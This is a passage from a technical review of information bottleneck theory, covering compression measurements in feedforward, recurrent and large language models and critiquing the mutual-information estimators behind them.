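The reduction to four numbers makes these curves hard to interpret. The method worked well on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots, but only two or four variables determined each of those images. By an earlier estimate, MNIST digits have 12 or 13 such variables. Butakov and colleagues also prove that even the best linear reduction can lose all the information of interest. Suppose T has one coordinate with a variance of 100 that is unrelated to Y, and another with a variance of 1 that determines Y. The first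 principal component keeps only the unrelated coordinate, so I(T;Y) falls to zero after the reduction. Some of the rises and falls in the MNIST experiment could therefore come from information moving into or out of the four measured directions.

### End-to-end and layer-wise training

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures how strongly two variables depend on each other by comparing their similarity matrices. It is high if images with similar pixels also have similar activations. For discrete variables, the normalised version, nHSIC, is in theory equal to

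Σ [p(x,t) − p(x)p(t)]² / (p(x)p(t)),

which is zero only if X and T are independent. If X is three coin tosses, nHSIC is 1 when T contains one of them, 3 when it contains two and 7 when it contains all three, so each extra bit roughly doubles it.

Like mutual information, nHSIC is in theory either constant or infinite in a deterministic network that gives every input a different activation. Changes in its estimate during training therefore depend on the chosen kernel and the finite sample.

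In *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, Sakamoto and Sato (2024) used nHSIC to compare end-to-end training with layer-wise training. End-to-end training, the standard method, adjusts every layer using the error at the output. Layer-wise training gives each layer its own small classifier and adjusts the layer using only that classifier's error. ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, reached a test accuracy of 93.9% on CIFAR-10 with end-to-end training and at most 89.9% with layer-wise training on the same loss function.

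With end-to-end training, nHSIC(X,T) fell slightly in the last layers of ResNet18 while nHSIC(T,Y) stayed high, as the bottleneck account predicts. The pattern was clearer in the deeper ResNet50 and in VGG11 with batch normalisation. With layer-wise training, both values fell in the last layers. But in LeNet-5, which has only five layers, end-to-end training raised both values in every layer, so there was no compression.

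In the middle layers of ResNet18, both nHSIC(X,T) and nHSIC(T,Y) fell with either training method. Those layers must still have held the label information, because the later layers predicted the label and could not have recovered lost information. nHSIC(T,Y) must therefore have fallen because the information took a form that the kernel did not detect. nHSIC(X,T) could have fallen for the same reason.

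Sakamoto and Sato also tried to prevent compression in layer-wise training by adding a reward for high nHSIC(X,T). Both values then rose throughout training, but test accuracy got worse. Preserving more of the input therefore did not close the gap with end-to-end training. The experiment does not show that compression helps, though, because the added reward also competed with the classification loss.

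### Clustering and information

In matrix-based entropy, tight clusters count as a sign of low information. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested this link between clustering and information at the end of training in about 500 models, including ResNet-18, VGG11 and the 121-layer DenseNet121. All the models had noise in the measured layer, so I(X;T) was finite. Adilova and colleagues measured clustering by the spread within each class relative to the distance between classes.

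In one group of models, the training objective penalised information about the input, and the network could reduce it by adding more noise. Models with tighter clusters tended to have more information. The rank correlation between cluster spread and information was −0.75 on the training data. In a second group, the noise level was fixed and the objective encouraged or discouraged clustering to varying degrees. The correlation was again negative, at −0.46, but positive in some sets of VGG11 networks.

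T can have little information about X because its clusters are tight, or because noise hides the differences between inputs, in which case the clusters look loose. But tight clusters can still contain a lot of information about X if there is very little noise. Adilova and colleagues warn that their results depend on the estimators they used. The results are still a reason not to treat a fall in a similarity-based measure as evidence that mutual information has fallen, even in networks where mutual information is finite.

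### The Generalized Information Bottleneck

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, changed the definition of compression. They start from synergy, the information that input features provide together but not separately. For N features X¹ to Xᴺ, they define it as

Syn(X → Y) = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Y) + I(Xⁱ;Y)],

where X⁻ⁱ stands for all the features except the i-th. Two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability give these values, in bits:

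| Target Y | I(X;Y) | Subtracted average | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the two independent features differ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The first of two independent features | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first feature, when the second is a copy of it | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Westphal and colleagues argue that networks generalise better when they combine features synergistically. To test this, they trained residual networks of eight depths on randomly cropped and flipped CIFAR-10 images. They trained a second network to predict each network's outputs from the original images. The larger the share of the output the second network could not predict, the smaller the generalisation gap (a correlation of −0.79). But this share measures how an image interacts with its cropping and flipping, not how the pixels interact with one another. It also grows if the second network predicts poorly.

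Their Generalized Information Bottleneck (GIB) maximises

I(Z;Y) − (1/(2βN)) Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) + I(Xⁱ;Q)],

where Z is the network's output. The sum, called the complexity term, replaces I(X;T), and compression means that it falls.

Q is a variable drawn from a distribution of outputs and labels that has been reweighted, which is meant to emphasise correct predictions. The weight of an output z and a label y is P(z,y) / (P(z)P(y)), the ratio of how often they occur together to how often they would by chance. For a classifier that is 90% accurate on two equally common classes, each correct pair has a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and each incorrect pair a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If the classes and the predictions are both balanced, scaling the weights to add up to 1 returns the original probabilities, so the reweighting has no effect.

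On a small task like the one used in 2017, the GIB showed compression with all five activation functions tested (tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish), while the standard information plane showed it only with tanh. On CIFAR-10, the GIB showed compression in residual networks of 20, 56, 80 and 110 layers, while the standard plane showed little or none. In the 20-layer network, the complexity term fell as the prediction term rose. Separate phases began to appear only at 56 layers.

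For their transformer, Westphal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, to sort news articles into four topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the paths varied widely between runs and started near the middle of the plane. They then tried "unlearning", first training the model on randomly shuffled labels for three epochs. After that, every run started in the bottom right-hand corner, and the paths were more coherent in both the GIB plane and the standard plane. Clear phases therefore appeared in BERT only after a step that normal training does not include, and they were visible without the new definition.

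All these results use binning, which Westphal and colleagues chose because it is fast enough to repeat throughout training. They also tried two other estimators, one based on smoothed probability densities (kernel density) and one that assumes a Gaussian form of dependence (Gaussian copula). The GIB results were:

| Networks | Binning | Kernel density | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five activation functions | compression in all | compression in all | frequent compression, often reversed later |
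| Residual networks, CIFAR-10 | compression at all depths | no interpretable pattern | no interpretable pattern |
| BERT after unlearning | coherent paths | fast fitting, then weak compression | no interpretable pattern |

The result for activation functions is fairly robust, but the one for residual networks depends on binning. For the residual networks, Westphal and colleagues reduced each image to 50 numbers and divided each number's range into 30 bins. With one number left out, there are still 30⁴⁹, or about 10⁷², combinations of bins for 5,000 images. If nearly every image has its own combination, the estimate of I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) is close to the entropy of Q, whatever the network does with the pixels. For BERT, the features were the numbers that identify words in its vocabulary, so each bin groups about a thousand mostly unrelated words.

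A changed definition could rescue the theory if it preserved the original claims and avoided infinite values. The GIB keeps the complexity term finite for classifiers, since the term cannot exceed the entropy of Q. Westphal and colleagues prove that, at perfect training accuracy, the GIB objective is never lower than the original one. This is because the complexity term is at most H(Z), which is at most I(X;T). It does not mean that the complexity term and I(X;T) fall together.

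The GIB also has no hidden representation T, so it produces one path per training run instead of one per layer. It therefore cannot show whether layers discard information or reach different trade-offs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, Q = Z = Y, and the complexity term on the training data depends only on the data. A network that generalises well and one that has memorised the same examples would end at the same point. The GIB is a new account of how outputs relate to input features, and its compression phase is not evidence for the original theory.

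### Recovering a layer's input

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, asked the narrower question of how much of a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. A convolutional filter responds to one small patch of its input at a time, so they sampled a single patch from each of 48,000 images instead of using whole layers. They passed the patches through the layer, fitted a linear decoder on 40,000 of them and tested it on the other 8,000. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reconstructs, from 1 for perfect reconstruction to about 0 for none.

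They applied this to nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In seven of the networks, the input to the first layer whose filters cover more than one pixel was almost perfectly recoverable, but recoverability had dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the last such layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again to 0.79 in the last layer.

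Most of this loss comes from the architecture, since layers with random weights lost similar amounts when given the same patches. Four more networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), brought the total to 13. Compared with random weights, trained weights changed each network's average recoverability across layers by between −0.103 and +0.039. The change was negative in 10 of the 13 networks, but in three of those it was smaller than 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider within the decoder's sensitivity.

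A better predictor of recoverability was the number of directions needed to describe 98% of the variance in a layer's input, divided by the number of output channels. Four ResNet50 layers of the same size and shape had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 and recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively. The layer whose input needed the fewest directions was the easiest to reconstruct.

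Training also had opposing effects on recoverability that partly cancelled out. Giving random weights the trained weights' singular vectors, which determine the directions a layer responds to, raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the relative strengths of those directions lowered it in all 13, as did copying how often each unit is active. In ResNet50, these three changes had average effects of +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall effect of training was −0.003.

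The study measured finished networks, so it cannot show whether there was a compression phase during training. High recoverability also does not mean that a layer preserves the original image, because a layer's input is easy to reconstruct if earlier layers have already reduced the images to a few simple patterns. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Random weights in the same layers gave the same average difference, so the difference came from the layers' inputs.

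Recoverability and mutual information can rank layers in opposite orders, because recoverability gives most weight to directions with high variance. Spiridonov and colleagues checked this with a Gaussian model of the patches in four ResNet18 layers, which let them calculate both quantities exactly. In the last three of these layers, the trained filters kept less mutual information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits compared with 261. But in two of those three layers, the input was easier to recover from the trained filters' outputs when noise was low.

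## Measurements on recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector of activations that serves as its memory of the sequence so far. At each step it combines the new input with the old hidden state to produce the next one, using the same weights every time. In theory, a state made of real numbers can hold the whole sequence, but its size stays fixed as the sequence grows, so recurrent networks might discard information more readily than networks that receive their whole input at once.

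### The past-future bottleneck

In the information plane of a recurrent network, X is all the inputs up to a given step, and T is the hidden state at that step. Y is the future of the sequence if the network makes predictions, or a label if it classifies whole sequences.

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby defined predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence. If each symbol in a string of zeros and ones repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, the last hundred symbols have an entropy of about 47 bits. Only the most recent symbol helps to predict what comes next, so the predictive information is 0.53 bits. According to *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, it is true in general that the predictive share of the past's information falls towards zero as the past gets longer.

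The past-future bottleneck is the information bottleneck with the past as X and the future as Y. It asks for the T that minimises

I(past;T) − β I(T;future).

Creutzig and colleagues proposed the past-future information bottleneck for modelling dynamical systems, as the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes. In the example, a hidden state that stores only the latest symbol has 1 bit of information about the past and all 0.53 bits available about the future. Storing more of the past would move the network to the right in the information plane but not up.

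A recurrent network can compress in two senses. Compression over training means that I(X;T) at a fixed timestep falls from one epoch to the next, as the 2017 account predicts. Compression over timesteps means that, with the weights fixed, the hidden state holds less information about the input late in a sequence than earlier. For example, a network that reads a handwritten digit as a series of pen movements needs to track the shape while the pen is moving, but at the end it needs only the digit, which takes at most 3.3 bits. Compression over timesteps could occur in a network that never compressed during training, so it is not evidence for the two-phase account.

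### Distance from the frontier

Dong and colleagues asked whether trained recurrent networks lie on the frontier of the past-future bottleneck. They took their test from an experiment on salamanders. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, showed salamander retinas a dark bar that moved like a weight on a spring, slowed by friction and pushed by random kicks:

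x(t+Δt) = x(t) + v(t)Δt
v(t+Δt) = (1 − ΓΔt) v(t) − ω² x(t)Δt + ξ√(DΔt).

Here x is the position, v the velocity, Γ the friction, ω the frequency of the spring, D the strength of the kicks and ξ a random Gaussian number. The present position and velocity contain all the information the past holds about the future, but knowing them exactly would take infinitely many bits. With a limited number of bits, how well a system can predict the future depends on which bits it keeps. In an example by Palmer and colleagues, 0.42 bits about the past provide 0.40 bits about the future if they mostly describe the position, but only 0.18 bits if they mostly describe the velocity.

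In recordings from 53 retinal cells, some small groups came close to the best possible trade-off between how much information they carried about the past and how much about the future. One group of five cells had 0.11 bits about the past, which allows at most 0.097 bits about the future, and it reached 98% of that limit, with an uncertainty of 39 percentage points. Every cell belonged to at least one group near the limit, although many groups were not.

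This process, called a Brownian harmonic oscillator, is useful for testing networks because all its variables are Gaussian, which allows an exact calculation of the frontier. The best T is a linear function of the past plus noise. If only one direction of the past matters, the frontier in nats is

I(T;Y) = I(X;T) − ½ ln(1 − λ + λe^(2I(X;T))),

where λ is the share of the variance in that direction that remains once the future is known. With λ = 0.1, the first nat about the past provides 0.75 nats about the future, and the next two nats together add only 0.39. When several directions matter, the optimal T brings them in one at a time as β increases, starting with the most predictable.

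Dong and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU on the oscillator, each with 32 tanh units. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) has a second memory vector, the cell state, and learned gates that control what enters it, what stays in it and what the network outputs. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler gated network. The networks learned to predict the next position. They trained on a continuous supply of new sequences, so they could not overfit.

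To make the information finite, Dong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the hidden state before it reached the output layer, and took this noisy copy as T. They added the noise only after training in one group of networks, and during training as well in the other. They then varied the strength of the noise and measured how much information T contained about the previous 18 steps and the next 18.

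The networks trained with noise came close to the frontier, while those trained without it fell well short, having kept information about the past that did not help with prediction. At the same noise level, the networks trained with noise had more information about both the past and the future than the others, so noise in training made them use the available capacity better rather than simply store less. LSTMs were less efficient than plain networks, possibly because they are harder to optimise.

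The gap could have come from poor estimates, so Dong and colleagues checked them. They knew the noise distribution, so they could calculate upper and lower bounds on I(X;T) without training a critic. With batches of 4,096 sequences, the lower bound cannot exceed 8.3 nats, so the bounds are reliable only below that value. For I(T;Y) they used InfoNCE, which has a similar limit. Both methods gave the correct values for the optimal T. The training objective did not explain the gap either. Networks trained with a contrastive objective, which trains the network to match a hidden state to its true future, had about the same trade-off, although the two objectives might differ more on sequences in which predicting one step ahead is not enough. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the information in T but left the trade-off unchanged.

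The gap depends on how one adds the noise. Nothing in noise-free training pushes a network to encode useful information in large differences in activation that noise would not hide. As with binning, rescaling the network's activations could move it in the information plane without changing its noise-free predictions. The result therefore shows that ordinary training does not arrange the hidden state to convey information efficiently when noise is added, which is a narrower claim than that the network remembers too much.

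Even so, the result counts against the claim that ordinary training brings networks to the frontier. It fits the more cautious view of Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), who expected that networks would need some randomness between layers to get close. Dong and colleagues compared networks only after training, so they did not test whether fitting and compression happen in separate phases.

### Drawings and small data sets

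Dong and colleagues also trained an LSTM with 512 units on drawings of sheep, each recorded as a sequence of pen positions. The exact frontier is unknown for such data, but networks trained with noise again had a better trade-off than networks given noise only after training. The networks trained with noise predicted held-out drawings about as well as those without noise, and their results varied less between runs.

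With only 100 training drawings, noise had a clearer benefit. All the networks eventually overfitted, but the strength of the noise strongly affected when this began. Information about the future stopped increasing once T contained about 4 nats of information about the past. Networks near that point also produced the best new drawings, while those with much more or much less tended to produce nonsense.

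In a further experiment, they trained a separate network for each of 11 kinds of drawing and assigned each new drawing to the class whose network gave it the highest probability. With 100 examples per class, more noise improved the predictions on held-out drawings. With 5,000, added noise no longer helped, but the networks could tolerate a lot of it without getting noticeably worse. Some noise improved classification at most data set sizes, and the best amount decreased as the data set grew.

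These experiments are better evidence on generalisation than a correlation between networks, because Dong and colleagues changed the noise and observed the effect. They support a limited version of the claim, which is that restricting information helps when a network has far too much capacity for its data. However, noise also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its activations, and the experiments cannot separate this from the effect of restricting information.

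### Comparison with optimal predictors

Marzen and Crutchfield (2022), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, tested networks on sequences for which the best possible predictor is known. A small machine with at most four states generates each sequence of zeros and ones. In the Even Process, for example, unbroken runs of ones always have an even length. An observer only has to remember whether the number of ones since the last zero is odd or even. If it is odd, the next symbol must be a one. If it is even, either symbol is equally likely. A single recurrent unit can keep track of this with the rule

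h(t+1) = x(t)(1 − h(t)),

which resets to 0 after a zero and switches between 0 and 1 after each one.

They compared LSTMs with two simpler methods. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed random weights in which only the output layer learns. A generalised linear model predicts from a weighted sum of the last few symbols. Each method learned from 2,500 symbols and then predicted the next 2,500. The figures are averages over 798 machines:

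| Method | Distance from the optimal trade-off | Shortfall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.8% | 21.5% |
| Reservoir computer | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Generalised linear model | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The LSTMs were closest to the frontier of optimal trade-offs but by far the least accurate. This is possible because a predictor that always outputs the more common symbol uses no information about the past and lies exactly on the frontier. As in the deterministic classification tasks studied by Kolchinsky and colleagues, a network can lie on the frontier without having learned anything useful.

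The accuracy figures are uncertain. In an earlier version by Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), LSTMs fell only 3.9% short on average and were the most accurate of the three methods. The 2022 version attributes their poor accuracy to overfitting, but both versions describe the same amount of data per machine, and the 2022 version still contains a passage from the earlier one that ranks LSTMs first. Both versions report that LSTMs were closest to the optimal trade-off, and that another method, which infers the generating machine from the data, could predict optimally with far fewer symbols.

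This comparison is also weak evidence about memory. Marzen and Crutchfield measured the entropy of the predictions, each a single 0 or 1, rather than the information in the hidden state. An LSTM could store the whole past and still score well if its predictions were simple.

### Compression during training and along the sequence

Alhussein, Wei and Akhavain (2023), in *Dynamic Encoding and Decoding of Information for Split Learning in Mobile-Edge Computing*, reported compression over training and over timesteps. In split learning, one part of a network runs on a phone and sends its activations to a part running elsewhere, so sending less information saves bandwidth. Their network predicted the speed of a 5G connection from 20 steps of data such as location, movement and signal strength. The part on the phone had two LSTM layers of 128 units, which they trained and then froze before adding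 a third layer of 32 units.

The estimates at the end of training were:

| Layer | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 2.3 |
| Second | 9 | 2.3 |
| Added third | 2.5 | 2.25 |

If these values are right, the third layer discards most of the remaining information about the input but keeps almost all the information useful for prediction. But Alhussein and colleagues used a different estimator for each column, a Gaussian copula for I(X;T) and kernel density for I(T;Y). They also do not mention adding noise to the network, so the curves over training may reflect only geometric compression, as in feedforward networks.

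The evidence for compression over timesteps is also unclear because the text and the caption define the plotted quantity differently. In the text, it is the information between all inputs up to step t and all hidden states up to step t. This cannot fall as t increases, because adding variables to either side never reduces mutual information. In the caption, it is the information between the input and the single hidden state at step t, which can fall. If the text is correct, the reported compression must be an estimation error.

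To save computation, they represented the first layer by its last four hidden states. They justified this by estimating how much information about the input the final state adds to earlier ones: 14.24 bits given the state just before it, 3.23 bits given the previous two, and 2.37 bits given the previous three. These estimates suggest that neighbouring states carry much of the same information, but they do not show that the first 16 states can be dropped. That would require estimating how much those states add to the last four.

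### LSTMs with binary states

Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, avoided most of these estimation problems by rounding each output of an LSTM layer to −1 or 1. A layer of ten units then has only 1,024 possible patterns, so they could estimate the entropy of the rounded outputs T by counting how often each pattern occurred on test data. This entropy equals I(X;T).

On several data sets, the entropy of T first rose along the sequence and then fell over the final steps. Kopp and colleagues propose that three mechanisms determine how far it falls:

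- **Separable classes.** At the last step, the training loss rewards outputs that identify the class clearly. If the network can separate the classes well, this pushes each class towards a single pattern, a binary version of neural collapse.
- **Shared weights.** The network uses the same weights at every step, so pressure to compress at the end also affects earlier steps at which its inputs and activations look similar.
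- **Limited capacity.** The outputs also feed back into the network and help it process later inputs. Using fewer patterns leaves less room for this, which works against compression.

To test the effect of separability, Kopp and colleagues removed the LSTM and directly adjusted the ten numbers before they were rounded, as if the network could produce any output. Each class then collapsed to one pattern. When they added a penalty for moving neighbouring points apart, the entropy stayed higher, but in some cases the classifier remained just as accurate. Training therefore produced compression that accurate classification did not require. They also proved that, with a fixed classifier, training locally moves each point towards the pattern with the lowest loss for its class, although with finite steps the point may never reach it.

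They tested the effect of shared weights on artificial sequences of 150 numbers from two classes, which differ only in how each number depends on earlier ones. Some networks received an extra input that was zero until the last step or the last ten steps, and so told them that the sequence was ending. This signal contained no information about the class. The averages over five runs were:

| End signal | Entropy at step 140 (bits) | Entropy at step 150 (bits) | Change (bits) | Epochs to learn the task |
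|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.06 | 97 |
| Last step | 5.2 | 3.4 | −1.81 | 53 |
| Last 10 steps | 5.3 | 2.5 | −2.87 | 59 |

Without the signal, the network compressed well before the end, whereas with it the network kept about 1.7 bits more until step 140 and then compressed sharply. This is good evidence that the early compression was a side effect of pressure at the last step. The network also learned faster with the signal, but the five runs without it varied too much (a standard deviation of 49 epochs) to establish the difference.

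A further experiment alternated informative stretches of input with stretches of pure noise. Networks trained on sequences that always ended with an informative stretch compressed during informative stretches, while those trained on sequences that ended in noise showed the opposite pattern. So a network tended to compress whenever its input resembled the end of a training sequence. The pattern was less clear when the uninformative stretches kept their usual structure and lacked only the difference between the classes. Networks then generally compressed in informative stretches and expanded in the others, and Kopp and colleagues could not establish why.

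The entropy of T can fall without the network forgetting its input, because Kopp and colleagues rounded only the outputs of the LSTM. The cell state, which also passes from one step to the next, was still made up of real numbers and could preserve much more. This may be why the entropy could recover after a fall. All these measurements follow trained networks along a sequence, so they do not show whether I(X;T) at a given step rises and then falls during training.

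### When compression helps or harms accuracy

Kopp and colleagues then asked whether compression goes with better accuracy. They trained networks with one or two layers of ten units on four data sets, with and without a signal at the last step. There were 30 runs for each setting, of which they discarded the worst three. The correlations between test accuracy and entropy averaged over the whole sequence were:

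| Data | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits as pen movements | 0.44 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Satellite measurements of land | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Electricity use of devices | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.31 |
| Artificial sequences of 30 numbers | 0.39 | 0.07 (not significant) |

Networks that kept more information tended to be more accurate, whereas these correlations would be negative if compression helped. Kopp and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the networks, which need all their patterns for the task. They suggest that compression may still help networks with spare capacity, but they did not test any such networks.

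The correlations may overstate the harm. Each one combines runs with and without the end signal, and the signal sometimes changed both entropy and accuracy. In the one-layer networks on artificial sequences, for instance, it raised average entropy from 6.43 to 6.88 bits and accuracy from 96.7% to 97.1%. Accuracy may have improved for a reason other than higher entropy, such as the signal letting the network use its outputs as memory until the end and only then for classification. With two layers, the signal raised entropy from 4.96 to 6.01 bits but accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. On the satellite data, it reduced the accuracy of one-layer networks from 82.3% to 81.1% without significantly changing entropy.

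Dong and colleagues' results fit the suggestion about spare capacity. Their 512-unit LSTM had far more capacity than 100 drawings warranted, and limiting its information helped. The ten-unit networks had too little capacity, and those with less information did worse. But the two studies used different data, tasks and ways of limiting information. A direct test would vary the size of one network on one task and vary the amount of compression at each size.

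### Text and larger recurrent models

Language is a harder case because later words depend on many details of earlier ones. In *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference*, Hahn and Futrell (2019) estimated the past-future frontier for English, Arabic, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. One LSTM turned 15 words into a noisy code, and a second LSTM predicted the next 15 words from it. The training objective penalised the information the code kept about the past, and Hahn and Futrell varied the strength of this penalty to trace the frontier.

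At first, the codes' information about the future grew roughly in proportion to their information about the past. Information about the future then levelled off, while information about the past rose to about 60 nats (87 bits), more than ten times the most the codes contained about the future. In a simpler test on English grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, the codes reached about 20 nats about the past but only 1.1 nats about the future. On these estimates, text has no sharp boundary between relevant and irrelevant information. A model that predicts as well as possible would have to store a lot of information about the past, with each additional bit improving its predictions less than the one before.

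The codes may contain less information than measured, because the method gives an upper limit. On an artificial copying task with a known answer, the method overestimated the information when trained on 3 million sequences and came close when trained on 6 million. The language data sets had only about 1 to 2 million words each.

Geadah, Kerg and colleagues (2020), in *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning*, studied small recurrent networks that predict text one character at a time. They let training adjust the shape of the activation function, which seemed to move towards shapes with less mutual information between the hidden state and the last two inputs. This is at most indirect evidence of compression, because they averaged the information estimates over networks with different starting settings and did not track each network's information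 during training.

There appears to be no information-plane study of a large recurrent or state-space language model as of December 2026. State-space models such as Mamba also update a state of fixed size at each step, but in a form that is faster to train. The closest studies measure something else:

- *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct text from the hidden state of a pretrained Mamba model and counts the missing words. A missing word may still be present in a form that the decoder cannot read.
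- *Rethinking Mamba in Speech Processing by Self-Supervised Models* (2024) estimates I(X;T) with a neural critic, but for speech models and from layer to layer, not over training.
- *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) measures accuracy. It compares RWKV-7, a recurrent design, with a transformer of equal size after training both only to recall pixels of a digit that they had already seen. On pixels they had not seen, RWKV-7 had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 and the transformer 0.50, no better than chance. When the context showed a different digit, RWKV-7 fell to 0.64.

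The last result suggests that a limited memory can lead a model to learn the structure of its input instead of copying it, which is close to the original intuition behind the bottleneck. But the two models differ in more than memory size, and nobody measured how much information either kept.

*L²M* (2025) shows that the size of the state in which a model stores its history limits how much mutual information between past and future the model can capture. The proof assumes that the state has finite precision or that the network stores separate pieces of information in nearly perpendicular directions, because real numbers with unlimited precision could hold any amount of information. A recurrent model's state has a fixed size, so the model has to discard some of a long enough text, whether or not training favours compression. A standard transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier word,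 so its memory grows with the text and does not force it to discard information.

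## Measurements during language-model pretraining

A standard transformer doesn't have to compress its context, but training might lead it to. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during this stage. Conklin and colleagues, at Princeton University and the AI company Cohere, used checkpoints to draw information planes for models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their paper, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is the most direct test of the two-phase account at this scale. They report that large models first expand and then compress their representations, approaching optimal compression. The expansion and contraction are probably real changes in the representations, but the measurements don't establish that the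 models discard information about their input.

### The soft-entropy estimator

The estimator comes from a doctoral thesis, Conklin (2025), *Information Structure in Mappings*, which proposed it as a smoother alternative to binning that needs far less memory. For one layer, it works like this:

1. Take the activation vector of every token in the sample and rescale it to length 1.
2. Draw 100 random directions and keep them fixed.
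3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each vector and each direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Divide the similarities by a small number ε and apply the softmax function, which turns them into 100 positive weights that add up to 1.
5. Average the weights over all tokens and take the entropy of the 100 averages.

In symbols, the weight of direction wᵢ for an activation vector t is

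qᵢ(t) = exp(cos(t, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(t, wⱼ)/ε).

To estimate I(X;T), one repeats the last step separately for the tokens that share each label x, averages the resulting entropies, weighted by label frequency, and subtracts this average from the overall entropy. Conklin and colleagues then divide the result by the logarithm of 100, so that values lie between 0 and 1, and average over all layers.

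The choice of ε matters because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. In 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically only about 0.014 away from zero, so without rescaling, all 100 weights would be almost equal. To make models of different widths comparable, Conklin and colleagues set ε to roughly 1/√(2d ln 100) for a layer of width d, or about 0.005 for 5,120 dimensions.

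Suppose the estimate uses three directions instead of 100, and a text consists of two equally common tokens, each with its own fixed activation vector. The vector identifies the token, so I(X;T) is 1 bit.

| | Weights, first token | Weights, second token | Estimate (bits) | True I(X;T) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors far apart | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Vectors closer together | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.07 | 1 |

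The estimate measures the mutual information between X and a single direction picked at random according to the weights, rather than T itself. Because the pick depends only on T, the data-processing inequality makes the estimate a lower bound on I(X;T), apart from sampling error. The estimate can therefore fall while I(X;T) stays the same, as in the table.

Conklin tested the estimator on samples from Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose entropy has an exact formula. After conversion to the same scale, the estimator's errors were small. It needed fewer samples than binning, although clustering was slightly more accurate in the wider spaces. Conklin notes that the conversion may add errors of its own, and that mixtures of Gaussians would resemble hidden states more closely but have no exact entropy formula. The widest model in the later study has layers with 20 times as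 many dimensions as the widest distribution tested.

### Cutting the context to a few tokens

For a language model, X should be all the text up to and including the current token, and Y the text after it. Conklin and colleagues count the whole continuation as Y, not just the next token, because the model also uses the current token's representation to predict later tokens, so errors in those predictions help to shape the representation during training.

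Most long contexts occur only once in any sample, so it is impossible to estimate an entropy for each. Conklin and colleagues therefore limited X to the last one to four tokens, and Y to the same number of tokens that follow. T is still the representation of a single token, which the model computes from up to 512 preceding tokens. They used 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages.

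To summarise a model's position in the information plane, they divide one estimate by the other:

optimality = I(T;Y) / I(X;T).

A value of 1 is supposed to mean that every bit the model keeps about its input helps to predict the continuation.

### Expansion and compression across models

The main results are for OLMo2, a family of open models with many published checkpoints. In the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, with X limited to one token, both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) rose early in training. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of the remaining time while I(T;Y) stayed about the same. The fall began as the model's prediction loss started to level off, much as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had found in their small network. On a plot of I(T;Y) against I(X;T), the path looks like a 7 (Bhatia, 2026, *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*).

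The 32B model followed a similar path. The 1B model expanded in the same way, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from a ratio of 1.

When X and Y were cut to three or four tokens, I(T;Y) fell along with I(X;T) in the 7B model, which does not happen in the compression phase of the 2017 account. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the two fall together because the text before a point and the text after it have nearly the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

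They also measured two other families, SmolLM2 and Pythia. The developers of Pythia trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens. Dividing the number of training tokens by the number of parameters gives a rough idea of how much data each model had to absorb for its size:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | about 40 | still expanding |
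| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | about 200 | compresses |
| OLMo2 7B | 4 trillion | about 600 | compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | about 4,000 | oscillates and drifts away |
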